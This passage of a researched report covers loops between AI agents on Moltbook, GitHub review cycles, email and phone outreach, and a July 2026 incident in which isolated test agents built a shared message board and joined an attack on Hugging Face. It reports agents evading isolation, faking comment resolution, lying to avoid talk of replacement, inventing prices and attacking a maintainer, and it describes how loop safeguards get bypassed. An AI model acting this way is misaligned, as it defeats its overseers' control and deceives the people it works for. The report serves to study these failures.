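A low R also doesn't prevent a flood of comments. Of the 11.25 million comments, 52.8 percent were on 3,504 posts, or 0.16 percent of all posts. That is about 1,700 comments per post, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. Limiting thread depth would have had no effect on these comments, but limiting how often one account may comment on a post would have removed most of them.

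Accounts repeated some messages word for word. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* lists a message about "drowning in text" that appeared 2,623 times and an advertisement beginning "yo fren" that appeared 1,521 times, both of which exact-match detection would have caught.

It is harder to tell whether the agents changed one another. *Form Without Function* reports that 91.4 percent of authors never commented in their own threads, and that direct replies and the posts they answered had 3.2 percent of their combined vocabulary in common. Both figures are weak evidence that agents paid little attention to each other. A reply of 20 different words, all taken from a post with 200 different words, would share only 10 percent of the combined vocabulary. An author may also read a comment, save it to memory and act differently later without replying.

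Agents may also respond to a post by writing a new one, and researchers miss these responses when they calculate R from comments. Some themes became common across the site. In Exame's sample of early posts, 16.7 percent referred to Crustafarianism, a joke religion based on crustaceans. Agents could have picked it up from each other, from their owners' instructions or from the site's most popular posts. Attention was concentrated enough to make the last explanation possible. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top 10 percent of posts received 96.64 percent of upvotes.

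To measure a message's influence on an agent, researchers would have to compare the agent's posts before and after it read the message with those of similar agents that had not read it. The public threads record what agents wrote but not everything they read.

### Who wrote the posts

If comments drew so few replies, timers and people must have produced most of the activity. There was no reliable way to tell who had written the posts on the site, though early reports often treated them as the agents' own ideas.

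Days after the launch, the security company Wiz found a database key in code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that the key allowed anyone to read and change the entire database. The database contained 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. One person could register millions of agents with a simple program, and people could post as agents by sending text directly to the API.

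Fortune (2026) reports that the database also exposed the agents' access keys and thousands of private messages. This weak security made possible at least one famous post, in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people had staged the post.

Gal Nagli of Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The owner count supports the claim about fleets, but it is weaker evidence of who chose the content, because an owner can leave 88 agents to run by themselves. Many of the 1.5 million registered agents may never have posted. The first-week archive that Eziz used contains 25,597 agent profiles, less than 2 percent of that total.

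Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to separate human prompting from autonomous activity by looking at when agents posted. The method in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) rests on the idea that an agent on a regular heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, while a person prompts it whenever they have the time or interest. Li took the intervals between each agent's posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

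CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

He left out comments because they react to what others post. He treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and a CoV above 1 as a sign of human prompting. An agent that posts at intervals of 29, 30, 31, 30 and 30 minutes has a CoV of 0.02. If a person prompts an agent several times in the evening and again the next morning, the intervals might be 5, 5, 10, 480 and 20 minutes, which gives a CoV of about 1.8.

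*Autoreflection* (2026), which examines three early Moltbook agents in detail, accepts that regular timing is good evidence of automation, because no person is likely to post exactly on the half hour, day and night, for a week. Irregular timing is much weaker evidence of a person, because an agent may react to a mention, retry after reaching a usage limit, stop when its owner runs out of tokens, or check the site and decide not to post.

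That last possibility alone can defeat the test. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook exactly every 30 minutes and posts after each check with probability p, independently of earlier checks. The intervals between its posts then have

CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts after one check in ten has a CoV of 0.95, just below the cutoff for human prompting, even though nobody prompts it. Its CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts after more than three quarters of its checks. Turning the computer off for part of the day has an even larger effect. If an agent posts every 30 minutes for eight hours and its owner's laptop is then off for sixteen, its CoV is about 2.6, which makes this fully automatic agent look more human on the timing test than the person in the example above.

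Regular timing shows only that a program controls the schedule. Li notes that an owner can have an agent post advertisements at regular intervals, so he also compared the timing with the posts' content and the owners' profiles. These comparisons can support his classification of the agents as a group, but they do not correct errors in classifying individual agents.

The errors affect how to interpret Exame's report that Li could not trace any of the network's viral episodes to a clearly autonomous agent. If the test recognized only 20 percent of agents as autonomous, and five viral episodes had started with randomly chosen agents, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the five started with an agent recognized as autonomous. Li's result shows that the viral episodes are poor evidence of spontaneous behavior, but it is weaker evidence that people were behind them.

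The text of a comment is sometimes better evidence than its timing. In comments on popular posts, Exame found 651 messages that seemed to contain instructions or drafts, including a note that the user wanted a short and genuine comment. A language model almost certainly wrote these comments under instructions. Many posts probably fall into this middle category, in which a person sets the subject and tone once and the software does the rest.

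### Moltbook under Meta

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, less than two months after its launch, according to the Associated Press article *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The price is not public. DW reported that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, joined Meta's research division for advanced AI.

Moltbook was still running on October 1, 2026, when Exame collected data from it. It listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3 percent, had a verified link to a human owner. An agent may have to pass a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for a machine, before it can post, but a person can set up a program to pass it.

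Exame compared posts from the site's viral phase with posts from June to September:

| Share of sampled posts | Viral phase | June–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the ten most active accounts | 6% | 52% |
| On consciousness and existence | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| On Crustafarianism | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| On building agents | 15.7% | 27.6% |
| On security and permissions | 6.8% | 13.8% |

Exame sorted the posts by keywords in their titles and first 500 characters, so its topic figures are approximate. Most of the change happened from June onward, about three months after the sale, and the data do not show whether Meta caused it. Ten accounts wrote half of the recent posts, so the new topics may reflect the interests of a few owners more than a change among agents in general.

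Three of the accounts Exame examined posted at very regular intervals of about three minutes. One account, vina, averaged 410 posts a day. Moltbook's public limit is one post every 30 minutes, or 48 a day, so vina posted at more than eight times that rate. Exame could not establish whether such accounts are exempt or Moltbook has stopped enforcing the limit.

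## Coding agents and automated reviewers on open-source platforms

Few comments on Moltbook drew a reply, but on GitHub, developers set up agents to answer each other, with one writing code and another checking it. The exchange takes place in a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. Reviewers comment on the proposal, the author revises it, and a project maintainer then merges the changes into the code or closes the request.

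### When a review cycle ends

With an agent on each side, the cycle runs as follows:

1. A coding agent opens a pull request.
2. A review bot reads the changes and comments on possible bugs or improvements.
3. The agent revises the code and pushes it, meaning that it uploads the new version to the pull request.
4. The push triggers another review, and the bot may comment on the revised code.

Suppose the first review contains five comments, the agent fixes everything the bot mentions, and each fix draws r new comments on average. The total then depends on r:

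r = 0.6: 5 + 3 + 1.8 + 1.08 + … = 5/(1 − 0.6) = 12.5 comments in all

r = 1: 5 + 5 + 5 + … = 50 comments after ten reviews, and still five per review

r = 1.2: 5 + 6 + 7.2 + … ≈ 130 comments after ten reviews, and rising

In the first case, the fifth review contains less than one comment on average, so the cycle soon ends. If the bot reported only real bugs, r should fall as the code improved. But a reviewer can suggest a different name or structure for almost any code, and a bot that always suggests another change keeps the cycle going however good the code is.

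The cycle also slows if the agent ignores some comments. If each fix draws 1.5 new comments but the agent acts on only 40 percent of them, each comment leads to an average of 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 new ones. Human developers accept only a minority of suggestions from CodeRabbit, a commercial review bot, according to research cited in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026). An agent instructed to address every comment would bring the ratio back to 1.5.

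People can also relay comments between the two agents. According to Cognition's *Closing the Agent Loop* (2026), people using its coding agent, Devin, once copied the review agent's comments to it by hand. In February 2026 the company let Devin respond to review bots automatically. Cognition says the feature "massively increased" the company's own token spending but left its pull requests with far fewer bugs. It sells Devin and gives no figures for either claim, but a longer cycle could well be worth the extra spending.

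### Recorded cases and an anecdote

No public thread seems to show a coding agent and a review bot that kept triggering each other and also give a count of the rounds. The best-recorded case is one-sided. *Three Race Conditions and an Elegant Insight* (Bob, 2026) describes how Bob, an autonomous agent, sent too many requests to Greptile, an AI reviewer that starts work when someone mentions it in a comment. A script checked Bob's open pull requests every 30 minutes and was supposed to request a review only if none had been requested before.

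On March 17, 2026, the agent, Bob, posted 45 requests for a review from Greptile, 34 on one pull request and 11 on another. GitHub had limited the script's queries, and the script took each failed query to mean that there were no earlier requests. Bob changed the script to assume that a request already existed when a query failed. The next morning, eight more requests appeared on another pull request because two of Bob's sessions had each checked for earlier requests before either had posted. Three more followed that afternoon. Bob then added a lock so that only one session at a time could check and post. A person named Erik later pointed out that Greptile reviews new pull requests automatically, and Bob stopped requesting first reviews.

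The requests came from a faulty timer more than from a conversation, since Greptile's answers did not trigger them. The account comes from the agent itself and doesn't name the repository. Its explanation is probably incomplete, because 34 requests at one every 30 minutes would take about 17 hours, and Bob writes that all of them came within a few hours. Overlapping sessions may have posted some of them.

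In another case, an agent answered itself. Mercer's *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?* relays a user's August 2026 report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code addressed a review comment and posted a reply, then received that reply as new feedback and tried to address it too. The user saw this four times in one session, across two pull requests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Flux made the same mistake on Discord.

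Claude Code posts through its user's account, so filtering by account name would not have helped. Its replies end with a fixed label, and Mercer suggests instructing the agent to ignore comments that carry it. This is similar to Moore's Auto-Submitted header, but the agent still uses a turn to read each comment, and the method works only if the agent follows the instruction. "Todd Mercer" is a pen name used by Aident, a company that promotes its own tool in the article, so the article is second-hand evidence.

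Bots were replying to themselves before coding agents existed. In October 2020, a bot in the openjdk/jdk repository, where developers maintain a version of the Java programming language, kept replying to its own comments on pull request 25. Each reply thanked the bot for commenting and explained the project's terms of use. Holmes (2020), in *[openjdk bot] keep adding duplicated message in PR* told a confused contributor that the team had noticed "the bots talking to themselves" and reported it. The exchange does not include a count of the replies.

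The closest match to the full cycle is only an anecdote. In *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* (2026), a developer describes a homemade agent whose reviewer kept requesting changes on large pull requests. After the changes, the pull request's description no longer matched the code, and an "infinite loop death spiral" continued until the system called the developer. The post includes no log or count of rounds, but the mechanism is plausible because adding fixes will not resolve the reviewer's objection if it is to the size of the pull request.

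In February 2026, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib closed an agent's pull request, and the agent then published a blog post attacking him. This episode differs in kind from escalation between agents because the target was a person.

### How often agents review other agents' code

Researchers have much better data on how many pull requests agents write than on what happens during review. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced AIDev, a dataset of 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the current version, which contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories.

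Selvanayagam and Ghaleb used a larger collection of public GitHub records, from January 2024 to April 2026, to find out which agents review which others. They identified each product by its accounts and the labels it leaves in text. Of 2.83 million pull requests by agents, 248,641, or 8.8 percent, had at least one review from an identifiable AI product. The product that wrote the code reviewed 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed 45,269; some received both kinds of review. The quarterly number of pull requests with AI reviews rose from under 100 at the start of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third quarter.

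The median time from opening a pull request to the first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the coding agent and reviewer were different products, and 4.7 minutes when they were the same product. About two thirds of the same-product pairs had no usable times. If later reviews took five minutes and the agent needed ten minutes for each fix, the two could complete 96 rounds in a day.

Other figures suggest that automated review is more common, but they measure different things. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the site involve an agent. That figure covers all reviews, including those of code written by people, while the 8.8 percent is a share of agents' pull requests. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding by He and colleagues that automated review has overtaken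 human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's count also misses products that leave no label, and a person may have reviewed many of the same pull requests.

Most of these pull requests probably never enter a long cycle. GitHub's Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on each pull request it had written and 1.49 on each one written by another product. Devin and Amazon Q showed a similar gap, averaging 58 to 65 percent more comments on their own product's pull requests than on others'. A small number of pull requests with many comments account for most of the difference. Some of those could be loops, but a single long review would look the same in these averages. The dataset includes the number of reviews by each bot and the times of the first and last, so researchers could search it for rapid repetition, but Selvanayagam and Ghaleb do not report doing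 so.

The content of the comments gives some reason to expect long cycles. By CodeRabbit's own labels, 29.2 percent of its comments on pull requests by OpenAI's Codex suggested restructuring working code, 20.5 percent concerned minor points of style, and 29.9 percent reported a possible bug. A reviewer can keep making the first two kinds of comment, about half the total, after the code works. On Copilot's pull requests, those two kinds made up 23 percent, although differences between the projects could explain the gap.

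Most available figures on revision involve people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, an increase far from runaway behavior. The paper also reports that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all. In a study of Claude Code cited by Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 45.1 percent of the pull requests that maintainers accepted had needed further changes, and the rest were merged as first written. That figure excludes rejected pull requests, where long, fruitless revision cycles are more likely to be found.

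### What the 59 percent figure measures

*Tokenomics* (Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Concordia University in Montreal, attributes 59 percent of an agent system's token use to code review. The researchers ran 30 small programming tasks, from generating Fibonacci numbers to building a chess game, in ChatDev, an open-source system that simulates a software company with agents in roles such as programmer, reviewer and tester. All the agents used GPT-5. The study did not examine pull requests on GitHub.

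The review stage, in which the programmer and reviewer discuss and revise the code, used 59.4 percent of tokens on average, about seven times the 8.6 percent used to write the initial code. Review used more mainly because the agents pass the full code back and forth and reread it, and rereading increases token use in any long exchange. Just over half of the review tokens were input, compared with 7 percent for the initial coding.

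Input tokens cost less than output tokens, so the gap is smaller in money than in tokens. At the Sonnet prices used earlier, where output costs five times as much as input, review costs a little over four times as much as the initial coding. Caching could narrow the gap further.

Salim and colleagues see the result as a sign of inefficiency and suggest having a person check the code before the review stage. But they measured how many tokens each stage used, not how many review rounds improved the programs. A high share for review could mean that the agents repeated themselves or that finding mistakes takes more work than writing a first draft. The study covered one system, one model and 30 tasks, so it is good evidence that review can use most of the tokens but weak evidence about any particular review bot.

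### Brakes, and how developers release them

GitHub has a safeguard against a common loop in which workflows keep starting other workflows. Workflows are scripts that GitHub runs after events such as a push, and they normally act on GitHub with a temporary key called GITHUB_TOKEN. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with this key do not start new workflows. If an agent inside a workflow uses the key to push a fix, the push does not start workflows that respond to pushes. If the fix updates a pull request, workflows that respond to the update wait for a person's approval. The rule covers only workflows, so a review service outside GitHub may still respond.

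This protection also keeps a project's automatic tests from running on the agent's new code, so developers can easily remove it while trying to get their tests to run. GitHub's documented alternative is to use a personal access token or the key of a separate GitHub app, which lets workflows start without approval. Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* likewise advises users whose tests don't run to stop passing GITHUB_TOKEN to Claude. The tests then run, along with any review workflow that the same push triggers.

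As another safeguard in these workflows, Claude Code refuses to start when a bot triggered the run, unless the developer has listed that bot as an exception. These refusals appear as failed checks, which gives developers a reason to add exceptions. In March 2026, Base44's *fix: allow gremlins bot to trigger Claude-based workflows* (2026) added a bot to the list in three workflows because its pull requests were failing. The thread shows no loop afterward, but those workflows no longer had this safeguard against that bot.

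Devin also ignores comments from bots by default. Cognition's *Bot comment settings* warns that accepting comments from all bots can cause an endless cycle and recommends a list of approved ones. Two details can defeat the default:

- Devin always processes bot comments containing the phrase "lint check failed", which automated style checks use.
- It recognizes bots by their account type or by a name ending in "[bot]", so a bot that posts through a person's account, as Claude Code does, would count as human.

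Even when other bots are approved, Devin ignores messages from its own reviewer that report no issues. Without this exception, such a message could start another run, much as the confirmations did at HurumoAI.

Cursor, another coding tool, also keeps bot comments from triggering its automations. In the forum thread *Automations*, a developer who wanted an automation to respond to CodeRabbit or Greptile asked why it never started. The reply explained that the filter prevents chained triggers and offered workarounds.

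Some tools allow the cycle but limit how often it repeats. Examples appear in CodeRabbit's *Auto review*, Kodus' *Why are code reviews paused*, the Cursor forum thread *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr*, and *Autonomous PR Review Loop*, which documents a workflow that sends review comments to Claude.

| Tool | Limit | What gets around it |
|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit | Pauses after a set number of reviewed commits (saved changes) | Setting the number to 0, or requesting each review by comment |
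| Kodus | Pauses after 3 pushes in 15 minutes by default | Pushing once every ten minutes |
| Cursor's Bugbot Autofix | 3 automatic fixes per pull request in 24 hours | Putting fixes in a new branch or pull request |
| Autonomous PR Review Loop | 3 rounds by default, then a request for a decision | Raising the limit |

The Kodus limit guards against bursts, so an agent that spends ten minutes on each fix could continue all day without reaching it. Cursor's limit came up when a user with 20 bugs wanted the fixes to continue. The reply suggested putting fixes in a new branch (a separate copy of the code) or a new pull request, where the limit does not apply. This would let the fixes continue but would also remove the protection against a loop.

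A cap on each run does not limit a cycle that keeps starting new runs, as was also true in the source code that Hou and colleagues scanned.

The Autonomous PR Review Loop also makes at most one request for a fix per commit. If three bots reviewed every push and each review led to a separate fix, one push would lead to three, and the fifth round would contain 3^5 = 243 pushes. Combining the reviews into one request limits this to one new push per round, and the limit of three rounds ends the exchange.

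A project can also avoid the cycle by having the bot review each pull request only when it opens. Anthropic's *Code Review* offers this setting, and Anthropic says that reviewing after every push costs the most. However, fixes pushed after the first review might then go unchecked.

An agent can also end a review too early. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, some agents mark every review comment as resolved without changing the code. The maintainers of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, therefore require a commit identifier before anyone can mark a comment as resolved.

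## Outreach agents meeting gatekeeper agents by email and telephone

A coding agent and a review bot normally both stop when a maintainer closes the pull request. Either party can similarly end a telephone call by hanging up, but neither party to an email thread can close it for the other. This difference matters when companies use agents to contact strangers and the strangers use agents to handle those emails and calls.

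Outreach agents write sales emails or place calls. Ratliff, for example, had HurumoAI's chief executive, the agent Kyle Law, pitch the company to investors. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), he says the agent can find hundreds of investors interested in AI, write to each of them and send the emails in about 15 minutes. Some of the addresses were wrong, and some recipients asked where the agent had found theirs.

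Gatekeeper agents sort mail or answer the telephone. Since 2018, Google's Pixel phones have been able to ask callers who they are and why they are calling, and Apple added a similar feature to the iPhone in 2025. Both show the caller's answer to the phone's owner, who decides whether to pick up. A long loop is unlikely when a screener asks only a question or two, because a sales agent has little to respond to. Loops are more likely with assistants that can hold a full conversation.

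### How a polite deferral keeps an exchange going

Suppose a payroll-software company's sales agent emails Dana, an office manager whose assistant agent answers her routine mail. The example is invented, but each step follows from how such programs commonly work.

1. The sales agent offers Dana a demonstration. Its software will send five follow-ups over three weeks unless somebody replies.
2. Dana's assistant decides that the email needs an answer. Ratliff sometimes has a cheap model make this decision and a more capable one write the reply.
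3. The assistant has instructions to be polite and not to commit Dana to anything. It writes that she isn't looking at payroll software this quarter, but that the company is welcome to check back.
4. The reply cancels the remaining follow-ups. A model on the seller's side sorts replies into "interested", "not interested" and "interested later", and it chooses the last.
5. The sales agent thanks Dana and asks which week next quarter would suit her.
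6. The assistant answers that her calendar for next quarter isn't open yet. The sales agent takes this as another delay and plans its next message.

If the assistant had not replied, the exchange would have ended after six emails. Its reply moved Dana from that fixed series into an open-ended conversation, in which the sales agent stops only when it gets a meeting or a refusal. The assistant has no authority to give either.

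A slow exchange of this kind would be easy to miss. If the sales agent writes every three days and Dana's assistant replies each time, the two agents send about 240 messages in a year. At 200 tokens per message and the Sonnet prices used earlier, without a cache, writing the messages costs 72 cents and rereading the conversation costs about $17, so each company pays roughly $9. Dana may see none of the messages, because her assistant reads such mail for her.

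Either side can shorten the exchange on its own. Suppose the sales agent answers every reply and gives up when it hears nothing. If the assistant answers nine messages in ten, the exchange averages 19 messages. If the assistant answers only half, the average falls to three. A clear refusal at step 3 would be better still, but the assistant needs permission to refuse on Dana's behalf.

Agents can also save false memories of a relationship. Ratliff finds it very hard to stop his agents from accepting strangers' claims to know them. If a message mentions a trip they supposedly took together, the agent replies warmly and saves the trip to its memory. A sales email that opens with "Great speaking with you last month" might likewise lead Dana's assistant to record a conversation that never happened and treat the next follow-up as mail from an acquaintance.

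### Why the mark for automatic replies does not help

Dana's assistant sends its replies through her ordinary account, so the mail server handles them like messages she has typed. The server does not add the Auto-Submitted header field, which keeps out-of-office programs from answering each other, so the sales software has no technical sign that a program wrote the replies.

A developer could make the assistant add the field, but this would end the exchange only if the sales software checked for it before a model read the reply. Sellers have little reason to mark their own messages, because marked messages are easy to filter out. It is also unclear whether an email counts as automatic if a model wrote it and a person approved it.

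Moore's limit of one notice to each sender in several days needs no cooperation from the other side. But an assistant that obeyed it could hardly arrange a meeting, which often takes several messages a day. A narrower rule might work better, such as one reply a week to anyone Dana has never written to. Ratliff now sets a similar limit inside HurumoAI by telling his agents to contribute to some conversations only once or twice.

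The assistant could also unsubscribe. Since 2024, Google has required one-click unsubscribing in marketing mail from companies that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Ordinary code can process that request, so no model has to interpret a polite reply. A sales agent that writes individual emails from an ordinary account may send too few to fall under the rule.

### What ends a telephone call

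A voice agent turns the other party's speech into text, has a language model write a reply, and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. It usually judges that the other party has finished by waiting for a short pause. Only one party can usefully speak at a time, which limits how fast the exchange can go. Two agents that speak 30 words per turn, at 150 words a minute, take 300 turns in an hour.

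An ordinary phone call also connects only two parties, so n is 2 in the formula for the branching ratio, and R cannot exceed 1 however much the agents talk. Dana's assistant, by contrast, could copy an email to five colleagues whose own assistants then reply.

Developers can usually set a silence limit, which ends a call after, say, 30 seconds without speech. This catches two agents that are each waiting for the other, but it can fail if one of them fills the pauses. Suppose a clinic's agent is waiting for an insurer's agent to check a record, while the insurer's agent is waiting for the clinic's agent to do it. After ten seconds, one asks whether the other is still there. The other says yes, and both go back to waiting. Each question restarts the timer, so it never reaches 30 seconds. A limit on the total length of the call would still end it.

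Voice platforms generally charge by the minute, so long calls are easier to spot on a bill. If each side pays 10 cents a minute, a one-hour call costs $12 in total, two thirds of what Dana's email exchange costs in a year.

American regulation is less useful against loops. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under robocall law, which generally requires the consent of the person called. The ruling mainly concerns mobile and home numbers and does not limit how long a call may last.

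### Ratliff's voice agents

In 2024, the year before the GibberLink video made calls between voice agents famous, Ratliff connected a clone of his voice to ChatGPT and a telephone line. Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024) includes several of the calls. In some, the clone talked to an AI therapist called Claire, which kept recommending short exercises. Ratliff later sent the clone to a human therapist, who also suggested exercises but remembered which ones they had already done. Claire may therefore have repeated itself because it kept a poor record of the conversation, which a longer or better-organized memory could fix.

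The first attempt to reach the human therapist failed at the telephone menu. A recorded message said to press one, the clone responded by asking how the therapist usually began with new clients, and the recording repeated. Ratliff had to abandon the session, which had cost about $90. Only the clone used a language model. The recording could not change its request, and the clone did not recognize that it was talking to a machine.

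Ratliff also had copies of the clone call each other, the subject of Shell Game's *Conversations With Myself*. One copy would ask about the other's children by name. The other would say that they were enjoying soccer and art, then ask about the first copy's children, who had the same names and hobbies. Neither copy remarked on the coincidence. Both had the same information about Ratliff, so neither had any that contradicted the other's answers.

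His current agents play startup employees, and he has let them talk for 30 minutes to an hour. As far as he can tell, they stay on startups and do not drift into philosophy unless their prompts encourage it. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that an assigned role delays the end states seen in Anthropic's open-ended conversations.

Some of these agents also hang up. When Ratliff raised the possibility of replacing Kyle Law as chief executive with Megan Flores, the agent in charge of marketing, the agent on the call would often claim to have another meeting, which did not exist, and hang up. Other agents did the same when he asked about their poor performance. The two copies of Opus 4 similarly left early when Anthropic let them.

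Ratliff still keeps a phone line on which his clone answers scam and sales calls. It has received hundreds of them, and Clearer Thinking quotes him as saying that they now often begin with an AI voice, which then passes the call to a human. The handover limits how long the two agents talk, but it does not necessarily shorten the call, because the clone can keep wasting the human scammer's time.

### Clinics' agents and insurers' telephone lines

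The largest reported numbers come from American healthcare, where clinics call insurers to ask whether a patient has coverage or why a claim is late. SuperDial sells voice agents for these calls and says it has completed more than 10 million of them (*SuperDial has made ten million calls between providers and payers*, a company announcement carried by Business News This Week). Successful requests took about four minutes per call attempt when an insurer's automated system answered, and 17 minutes or more when the agent reached a human representative.

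These figures suggest that most successful calls between machines are short, but they are weak evidence about loops. They leave out failed requests, where loops are most likely. They also give the time per attempt rather than per request, so a request that needed five attempts would take 20 minutes. An insurer's "voice automation" may also be an ordinary recorded menu, not a language model. SuperDial could settle much of this by publishing how many calls in its logs ended at a time limit.

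In the same announcement, SuperDial's chief executive, Sam Schwager, warns against "two bots arguing with each other faster". The company wants agents to look for the information in electronic records or on the insurer's website first and to call only if something is missing. SuperDial has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells the service, but avoiding a call does prevent the two agents from getting stuck in a loop on it.

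Long calls also affect other callers, because each one occupies a line. The average number of lines in use equals the number of calls per hour multiplied by the length of a call in hours:

60 calls an hour × 4 minutes each: 4 lines

60 calls an hour × 17 minutes each: 17 lines

A call center with 15 lines could easily handle the first load but not the second. The shortage of lines keeps the traffic from growing without limit, but it leaves callers waiting on hold.

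Two competing vendors, Infinitus and SuperDial, say that something like this has happened. Infinitus describes long calls by poorly designed agents that tie up insurers' phone lines. SuperDial's *Why Are Insurance Payors Starting to Reject AI Agent Calls?* makes almost the same complaint. Both vendors blame other companies' agents, say that insurers still accept calls from their own, and give no figures.

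Insurers' own notices confirm that they receive such calls and that some object to them:

- Fidelis Care (2024) told clinics that it could not accept calls from AI or other automated systems, and Fidelis Care (2026) posted the same notice again two years later.
- Central Health Medicare Plan's *Immediate Compliance Required* (2026) prohibits clinics in its California network from using synthetic voices in any call to the company.
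- Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' *Information regarding Artificial Intelligence (AI) calls* reports an "influx" of calls from AI vendors. It counts them against an incentive linked to electronic self-service, which gives clinics a financial reason to call less.

None of the three notices mentions loops or reports how long the calls last. Fidelis Care says its staff must speak to a live person to protect patients' information. The notices therefore show resistance to automated callers, but runaway calls may be only one reason for it.

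### Calls that end and start again

The clearest account of a call going in circles involves an agent and a human. Newmoney, a Greek business site, relays a Business Insider report about a claims worker at a Californian insurer who received repeated calls from one law firm's agent. She had to ask whether the airbags had opened and which repair shop the client preferred. The agent did not have all the answers and repeated that it had already said so. It then asked to stay on hold for a colleague, who never came.

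One insurer required an employee to stay on the line as long as a law firm's AI agent kept responding, which could take about five minutes. Like a program that must answer every message, she could not end the exchange herself. Another AI system graded her calls for empathy and marked her down for how she treated the agent, so she had to correct the scores by hand. If the insurer replaced her with a voice agent that followed the same rule, only a time limit or the law firm's agent could end the call.

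Such meetings could become more common as both sides adopt the technology. Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth’s $3 Billion AI Push Has Bots Calling Doctors* (2026) reports that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has tested agents that call doctors' offices to make appointments. Consumers can have Grok Bot call a business for them, according to PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook*. A second Newmoney article says that calls from AI agents are still a small share of the total but are rising quickly.

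Consumers' agents can also make false claims when they negotiate. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a journalist's agent kept restating what a customer-service representative had told it, said it was disappointed, and invented lower rates at competing companies. A human representative may doubt such a claim, but an agent with permission to match competitors' prices might accept it, as a supplier did when Opus 5.5 lied in Vending-Bench.

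Limits on individual calls do not stop an agent from calling again. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the Clearer Thinking podcast, once clicked a button to reserve a table at a Thai restaurant without realizing that it would start an AI calling service. The agent kept calling the restaurant for two days, and he could not find how to turn it off. If it called every half hour for ten opening hours a day, it would have made 40 calls, and each could have ended normally within a minute. A daily limit on calls to the same number would have stopped it on the first day.

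The restaurant could also have blocked the service's number, if the service always called from the same one. Infinitus and SuperDial both say they call from consistent, recognizable numbers so that insurers can identify them. Such numbers partly serve the same purpose as Moore's header field.

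## An investigated incident: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent must use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden string of characters called the flag.

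*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

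### How isolated agents came to share a channel

The first known request dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note in an internal service for installing software packages, asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. On June 27 an alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on July 7.

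The agents had a new board within about a day. On the evening of July 8, one of them started a second board, which most of the others eventually used. That agent had concluded that its task was impossible, because the specified flaw could not reveal the flag, and it had noticed traces of other agents in the shared service. It posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

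OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in batches, and each was already working when it found the board, so none of these messages needed to start a new run. A message could change what an agent did next, but OpenAI's launches determined how many agents there were.

The agents replied to each other far more often than agents on Moltbook did. Of about 63,000 messages with readable content, 24,778 (39 percent) had the form of a reply to or from a named agent, compared with 6.6 percent of comments on Moltbook. Wijk and colleagues think 24,778 is an undercount. If the automatic classification is roughly right, the branching ratio was at least 0.39. Even an exact ratio would understate the effect of some messages, because one posted discovery could redirect hundreds of agents that never replied to it.

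### Roles, rules and a shared mistake

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Agents could hand their work to others before their budgets ran out, so a project could last longer than any single run.

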